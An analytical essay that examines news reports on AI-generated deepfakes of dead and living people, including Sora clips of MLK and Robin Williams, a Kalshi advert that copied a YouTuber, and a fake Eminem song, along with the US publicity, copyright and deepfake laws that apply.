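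AAP's *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* offers stronger evidence, though not about Sora. It describes a Facebook page with a picture captioned "liberation of the Auschwitz camp", in which the prisoners are well dressed and well fed. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs the Landecker Digital Memory Lab, said that such distortions lend credence to Holocaust deniers. But she also worried about the obvious remedy of blocking prompts on the subject. Many models already refuse prompts containing words like "Hitler" or "Holocaust", and she argued that if people come to rely on AI for information, blocking this subject but not others risks "making the Holocaust invisible".

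Some researchers doubt that convincing fakes do as much damage as people fear. One told NPR, in a story on Michigan Public (2025), that "society hasn't really decayed because of deepfakes" and that few of them gain traction. The researcher was speaking three days after Sora 2 came out, too early to judge what a free app would change. The fake protest clips that Rubinson and Chomnalez found two weeks later did gain traction, though they were about current news, not the dead. Saint Laurent was concerned about distrust of real news rather than belief in fakes. She told AFP that many people don't believe misinformation, but they "see real news and they don't trust it anymore".

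A clear label would stop most people from mistaking a fake Fred Rogers for the real one, but it would not help a daughter who keeps receiving videos of her father. OpenAI's watermark therefore did little for families. Requiring the family's consent would help the daughter, but OpenAI's offer to estates did little about deception because viewers could still mistake an approved fake for old footage.

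### What US law offers estates

Tangermann writes that estates face "an enormous legal grey area" and supports this by quoting Adam Streisand, a lawyer who has represented several estates. But Streisand told NBC nearly the opposite: "The challenge with AI is not the law." He was worried about enforcement, and whether courts run by human beings could keep up with "an almost fifth-dimensional game of whack-a-mole". Estates do have rights they could use, though the extent of those rights is uncertain.

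Defamation law barely helps relatives of the dead. Defamation means harming someone's reputation with a false statement, and in the United States the claim generally ends when the person dies. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, a California Law Review article, quotes a court's reasoning that the dead have "no extant reputation to injure". Rhode Island allows suits over defamatory obituaries, but only those published within three months of the death. Relatives can't easily sue over their own distress either. Courts have accepted such claims over photographs of a death, but not over embarrassing images of the dead person's life, which most of the Sora clips resemble more closely.

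The right of publicity is more promising. It lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and some states treat it as property that heirs can inherit. In California it lasts for 70 years after death. The state used to exempt films, television programmes and other "expressive works", according to a California State Assembly analysis, but an amendment that the law firm Davis+Gilbert dates to 1 January 2025 closed much of this gap. Under the law's text on Counsel Stack, anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead celebrity in an audiovisual work without consent owes the estate $10,000 or its actual losses, whichever is greater.

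That amendment had been in force for nine months when Sora 2 came out, and Tangermann doesn't mention it. It may not settle much, because it exempts satire, parody, criticism, news and documentaries. A court would have to decide whether Fred Rogers swearing at his crew is parody. It might also have to decide whether an estate can sue OpenAI or only the user who typed the prompt. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what other people post, and according to Rowe nobody yet knows whether it covers the output of AI companies. Kazaryan expected the uncertainty to last another two to four years unless Congress acted.

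New York strengthened its own law on 11 December 2025. Using a dead celebrity's digital replica in an audiovisual work there now requires the heirs' consent, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that the law protects only people who were domiciled in New York when they died and whose likeness had commercial value. It therefore does not cover Hawking, who lived in England.

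A federal law could replace this patchwork. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES bill, which would make online platforms remove unauthorised deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill championed by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Any such law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Munshi notes that the Supreme Court held in 2012 that speech doesn't lose its protection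 merely because it is false.

*A Right to Be Left Dead* criticises the state laws for treating the dead and the living alike, and proposes a narrower right. It would last for a limited time, give weight to instructions in a person's will, and depend on whether the person had exploited their likeness commercially while alive. Robin Williams would be a strong candidate, since Donaldson (2026), in *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, describes him as "explicit in his desires" not to be used in this way. Most people leave no such instructions, so their families would have less to rely on under a scheme like this.

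### The pause on Martin Luther King Jr.

Tangermann wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether OpenAI would rein in the videos. It did so for Martin Luther King Jr. on 16 October 2025, when OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop generating videos of him. Users had made clips of King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). AFP reported others in which he makes monkey noises during the "I Have a Dream" speech. Clips like these insult many people besides King's family, which is a reason to block them regardless of any estate's rights.

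OpenAI gave a different reason. *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) quotes the joint statement, in which OpenAI again acknowledged the free speech interests but put the family's control first. OpenAI called the block a pause while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. It also invited requests from estates, this time without limiting the offer to the "recently deceased". King had been dead for 57 years, so the original offer would have suited his case poorly. In December, however, a spokesman again described the offer to AFP as being for the "recently deceased".

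It is therefore hard to say what OpenAI's rule was, or whether it had one. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a historical figure or whether each estate would have to apply separately. Bernice King suggested a possible distinction when she pointed out that her father had never held elected office. But OpenAI didn't adopt it. Creative Bloq reported that after the pause users could still generate Hawking and Queen Elizabeth II as well as John F. Kennedy. The simplest explanation for the pause is that King's estate was well organised and the clips of him were indefensible.

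Fortune (2025) reported that by November OpenAI had cracked down more widely on videos of public figures. In December, Hany Farid of Berkeley told AFP that OpenAI had "mostly" stopped the King videos but still let users take the identities of many other celebrities. He added that some other company's model would make whatever Sora refused. That month, after the alleged murder of the film director Rob Reiner, AFP's fact-checkers found AI-generated clips of him circulating online.

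### The fake Robin Williams recording

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, but AI videos of the dead continued to appear. *Copiii regretatului Robin Williams denunță ce se întâmplă pe internet* (Jucan, 2026) reports that Robin Williams's three children revived his Instagram account that August and dedicated it to his memory. *Дети Робина Уильямса решили защитить его образ от ИИ-подделок* (Венжега, 2026), citing Variety, reports that they planned to post verified photographs, videos and memories and to counter AI copies of his voice and appearance. The account can't remove fakes, but viewers who doubt a video can look there for verified material.

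On 21 September Zelda Williams complained on X about a supposed "private video" in which her father talks about conspiracies. The next day Tangermann (2026), in *Robin Williams' Daughter Horrified by People Creating AI Conspiracy Videos*, described a pixelated 13-second clip from the site. In it, the fake Williams says he has been in the industry for a long time and has "seen things", and that the people at the very top "worship something much darker" than power. Tangermann writes that this may not be the clip she meant, though its popularity makes it likely. The article's opening wrongly places Williams's death "almost a decade" ago. He died in August 2014, more than twelve years earlier.

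Users had shared the clip thousands of times and given it over 11,000 likes. A community note on X, a correction that users write and rate, identified it as a deepfake falsely presented as a private recording from 2013. Tangermann blames "gullible netizens" for spreading the clip, but the share and like counts don't show how many of them believed it, or how many shared it before the note appeared. Williams thought it "not even particularly convincing", and said any fan who fell for it must have watched her father's films on mute.

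In 2025, Zelda Williams was mostly asking people to stop sending her slop. Now she accused the clip's maker of using a dead man to make an argument "more convincing", and asked who was really manipulating the public. Martinez quotes the same post in *Robin Williams’ Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*, so Futurism isn't the only source for it.

This clip supports Tangermann's warning about false history far better than anything in the 2025 article. Its maker wanted people to think it was real, and the low picture quality probably helped. *A Right to Be Left Dead* argues that the dead need less protection in one respect, because audiences are less likely to be misled by an endorsement from a dead person. The clip exposes a weakness in that argument, because its maker dated it to 2013, when Williams was alive and could have said what it shows him saying.

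A satire exemption would be a poor defence for a video presented as genuine, so the family might have a good case under California law if they could find whoever made it. IBTimes UK's *Robin Williams' Inner Circle Recalls His Painful Final Moments* (2026) reported that the family was still fighting misleading AI videos of Williams in early October.

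## Living people copied by AI, and Google's Veo

Google had a video model with sound four months before OpenAI did. Collins (2025), in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*, announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. It made eight-second clips with synchronised speech, and according to Google's *Break the silence with Veo 3*, every frame carried SynthID, a digital watermark that identifies the video as AI-made. Within days users had posted fake news segments in several languages, including one in which an anchor falsely announces the death of the author J.K. Rowling (Time, quoted in The Week's *Unreal*). Euronews (2025) described a fake reporter at a border who admits a few seconds into the clip that there is no war and "it's all AI". DW found a fake street interview in which a British woman says she will vote for the Reform party. A faint "Veo" in the corner showed that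 the clip was AI-made, but one commenter only wondered how much someone had paid her. SynthID is invisible, so it only helps people who check the file for it.

No article about Veo can be confirmed as Tangermann's. Futurism covered the launch, writing that Google's marketing "doesn't fall too far short" and treating the sound as the real advance.

By late 2026 Google was replacing Veo in its Gemini app with Gemini Omni. The new model builds on Veo and can also edit real footage, as Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model can turn real videos* (2026) reported when it launched in May. Google's *Gemini Omni* advertises that users can swap the characters in a video by typing a request. It also offers avatars that only their owners can use, a stricter rule than Sora had for its cameos. The latest version makes 15-second clips and costs 30% less, according to Nangia (2026), in *Gemini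 Omni 1.2 Flash*. Developers can still use Veo 3.1, which Google will retire no earlier than May 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*.

### The Kalshi advert

In September 2025 the YouTuber Elliot Choy uploaded a video about moving into a New York apartment. A year later YouTube showed Choy an advert for Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. It was the apartment video, but with a white man who doesn't exist in place of Choy, who is Asian-American. Tangermann (2026), in *Kalshi Admits That It Took a Random Guy's Video*, covered the story on 24 September, the day after Choy posted a comparison of the two videos on X. (Tangermann spells the name "Elliott"; Choy's own account has one "t".)

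NPR correspondent Bobby Allyn posted a reply from Kalshi on X, in which a representative said that the advert was "old", that Kalshi no longer used AI-generated adverts, and that it was reviewing its relationship with the agency responsible. The advert can't have been very old, since the video it copied was only a year old. Lyon (2026), in *Kalshi's AI ad turned an Asian YouTuber into 'a white dude'*, pointed out that the advert's age also doesn't explain why it was still running that week. Lyon also described a second AI-generated Kalshi advert that people were mocking on X at the time, a Pixar-style cartoon about a couple with money trouble. It may also date from before Kalshi's change of policy.

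Kalshi's reply doesn't fully support Tangermann's headline. Kalshi confirmed that the advert was real and pointed to an agency, but in the words Allyn relayed, it didn't concede that it knew where the footage had come from. Kalshi paid to run the advert, so this doesn't excuse it, but taking a stranger's video is worse than failing to ask an agency where it got one.

Tangermann writes that nobody had identified the agency, or established how many other influencers Kalshi had copied and whether it meant to make things right with them. His wording implies that there were others, and an earlier complaint gives this some support. Awful Announcing reported that the Canadian creator Pushpek Sidhu had accused Kalshi of recreating a video of World Cup predictions word for word, without payment or credit. But that case involved remaking a script, and the report doesn't indicate that Kalshi used AI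 to alter Sidhu's footage.

Tangermann calls the Choy advert a deepfake, which is an odd fit, since the advert kept Choy's video and removed Choy.

Tangermann also writes that Allyn "first noticed the trend" in July 2025. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) covers a slightly different practice, identifying two TikTok accounts on which AI-generated people recited the exact words of real creators, including the "ums". One repeated a creator's monologue about a false rumour that officials were installing incinerators at an immigration detention centre in Florida, and the AI copy had more than 200,000 views. Another copied Ali Palmer, a creator in Dallas, who told NPR that it felt "like a violation of privacy" and that reporting copies to TikTok had achieved nothing.

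NPR had better evidence than a typical Futurism article. Hany Farid of Berkeley ran the videos through a forensic tool and concluded that they were AI-made. Darren Linvill of Clemson University agreed, and noticed that the supposed speaker's voice changed from one video to the next. NPR acknowledged that it couldn't identify who ran the accounts or why, and that it was difficult to gauge how common the practice was. It didn't report that any company was using the method in adverts. The Kalshi case therefore looks like an escalation, from anonymous accounts chasing views to a company selling a product, but two accounts and one advert are weak evidence of a trend.

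Tangermann's main addition was the charge of "whitewashing". Following Choy, he notes that Stanford University had been caught only hours earlier using AI to replace a student in a photograph with a Black woman who doesn't exist. The comparison is useful because both organisations treated a real person's race as something to edit, though in opposite directions. It is unclear why the agency made Choy white. It may have wanted a white presenter, or it may have wanted to disguise the source and accepted whatever face the software produced. Tangermann also finds it ironic that Choy has promoted Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but advertising a chatbot doesn't give anyone permission to copy Choy's videos.

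### A fake Eminem and a willing Gal Gadot

Two weeks earlier, Tangermann (2026), in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song*, described a YouTube track called "I'm Back", in which an imitation of Eminem's voice raps for almost twelve minutes. It had well over 100,000 views after about a week. It ranked above several of the rapper's real songs in a search for "Eminem", including a 26-year-old one with the same title. The upload lacked YouTube's AI label. A disclaimer in the description called the track "fan-made" and "for entertainment purposes only", but the passage Tangermann quotes doesn't mention AI.

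The main objection here is that the song deceives listeners. Tangermann quotes people congratulating Eminem in the comments ("Really Proud of you Eminem!!"), which is more direct evidence of belief than the share counts for the fake Robin Williams recording. The comments don't show that the song fooled "countless users", though, because most of the 100,000 views came with no comment and some of the praise could be jokes or spam. Tangermann also thinks the low-quality beat and "plasticky" vocals should have revealed that the song was fake. If so, the search ranking may matter more than the quality of the imitation, because people who search for Eminem and find a song near the top have little reason to listen for flaws.

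In *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin*, Tangermann (2026) criticises Gal Gadot for defending Doug Liman's film "Bitcoin", in which she chose to appear. (Only the headline misspells her name.) The producers had disclosed in a casting call that they might use AI to "adjust" performances and that actors would work on a capture stage instead of on location. Gadot said on a podcast that she was afraid of AI but was learning to use it because "the train has left the station". Her lawyers had spent six months on the AI terms to make sure that AI had nothing to do with her own performance.

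Tangermann objects that AI is "actively putting human performers out of work" and that Gadot is helping it do so. The article weakens this objection by opening with her much-mocked "Imagine" video and her line readings, which have no bearing on anybody's job. The film's effect on employment is also more complicated than the article suggests, because it employs Gadot, Casey Affleck and Pete Davidson. If the actors never leave the stage, the jobs most obviously at risk are those of the people who find locations, build sets and light them, and perhaps those of extras.

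Kalshi's earlier advertising is better evidence of AI's effect on jobs. During the 2025 NBA Finals, it ran an advert that P.J. Accetturo had made with Veo 3. According to PetaPixel's *The ‘Most Unhinged’ AI-Generated Gambling Ad Ran During the NBA Finals* (2025), Accetturo worked alone for two days, generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones, and said the advert cost 95% less than traditional advertising. That figure comes from someone selling the service. NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025) observed that such an advert might normally suggest weeks of work by agency staff, film crews and actors. Those people can lose work to AI video even when nobody's likeness is stolen.

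Gadot's reply, that actors must work with AI "or be out of the game completely", fairly describes the choice many performers face, but it is a weaker defence of the film. A star with six months of legal advice can set conditions, but an unknown actor answering a casting call may have to accept whatever the producers offer. If refusing means leaving the profession, that actor's consent is little evidence that the terms are fair.

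The word "slop" can obscure the differences between the complaints in Tangermann's articles. In the Kalshi article, the main complaint is lack of consent. The Eminem article also mentions that YouTube's imitators work without artists' permission, but it is mostly about the listeners they mislead. Only the Gadot article is mainly about lost work, although the Kalshi article begins with companies using AI to cut costs. Fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved. If Kalshi had paid Choy for the video, viewers would still have seen an invented man presented as a real one. A prominent AI label on "I'm Back" would have told listeners that AI was used, but the song would still have lacked Eminem's permission. Gadot gave her permission and the producers disclosed their plans, but neither protects set builders' jobs.

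### What the law gives the living

US federal law gives people no general right in their own likeness, a gap the NO FAKES bill is meant to fill. The main federal statute on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers only intimate images, so it would not help Choy or Eminem. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, real or AI-made, without the person's consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

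Choy's best claim is probably under copyright law, which protects the video but not a person's face. The maker of a video normally owns the copyright, including the right to make altered versions, so replacing the person in the footage doesn't make the rest free to use. Choy could send YouTube a takedown notice without registering the video, but an American creator has to register a work before suing. The creator can usually claim fixed statutory damages and legal fees only if the registration came before the copying or within three months of publication. Otherwise Choy would have to prove actual losses or Kalshi's profits from the advert.

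Copyright may also help the creators in NPR's report, whose words AI personas recited. A recorded monologue can qualify for protection, though the news it recounts can't. Copying a sufficiently original script word for word can infringe copyright even if someone else performs it, although Awful Announcing thought that Kalshi's alleged copying of Sidhu "might not be illegal".

State right-of-publicity laws do not clearly cover the Kalshi advert, because they protect people whom an audience can identify, and the agency had removed Choy's face. In California, anyone who knowingly uses a living person's name, voice, photograph or likeness in advertising without consent owes $750 or the person's actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any further profits from the use. New York requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade.

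In 1974 a federal appeals court let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher pursue a case against a tobacco company over an advert that didn't show his face, because viewers could recognise him from the markings on his car. Choy could still try a similar argument about the apartment and the original video, but would need to show that viewers made the connection.

Another New York law applies more directly to the invented man. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people who aren't recognisable as anyone real, when they know an advert contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. It is less clear whether the law covers adverts made earlier but still running, and it doesn't compensate the person whose video was copied. Kalshi declined to take part in a separate inquiry, by the industry's own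 watchdog, that touched on federal endorsement guidelines. BBB National Programs announced in *National Advertising Division Will Refer Kalshi to Regulatory Authorities* that the case would go to regulators, including state attorneys general.

Eminem has a stronger claim over his likeness than over copyright. Federal copyright law lets people imitate the sound of a recording, provided they don't copy the recording itself or the underlying song. But Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice against simulations as well as unauthorised recordings, and federal trademark law allows claims over false suggestions of endorsement or origin. The uploader would presumably point to the "fan-made" disclaimer in the description, but a court could ask how many listeners had opened it, and the comments Tangermann quotes would help Eminem's lawyers.

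Performers who agree to work with AI get their protection from contract law. Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce a clause if it lets a producer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the performer. Gadot hardly needed that rule. It would matter more to an unknown actor who signed the standard form, though it wouldn't oblige a producer to hire that actor on better terms.
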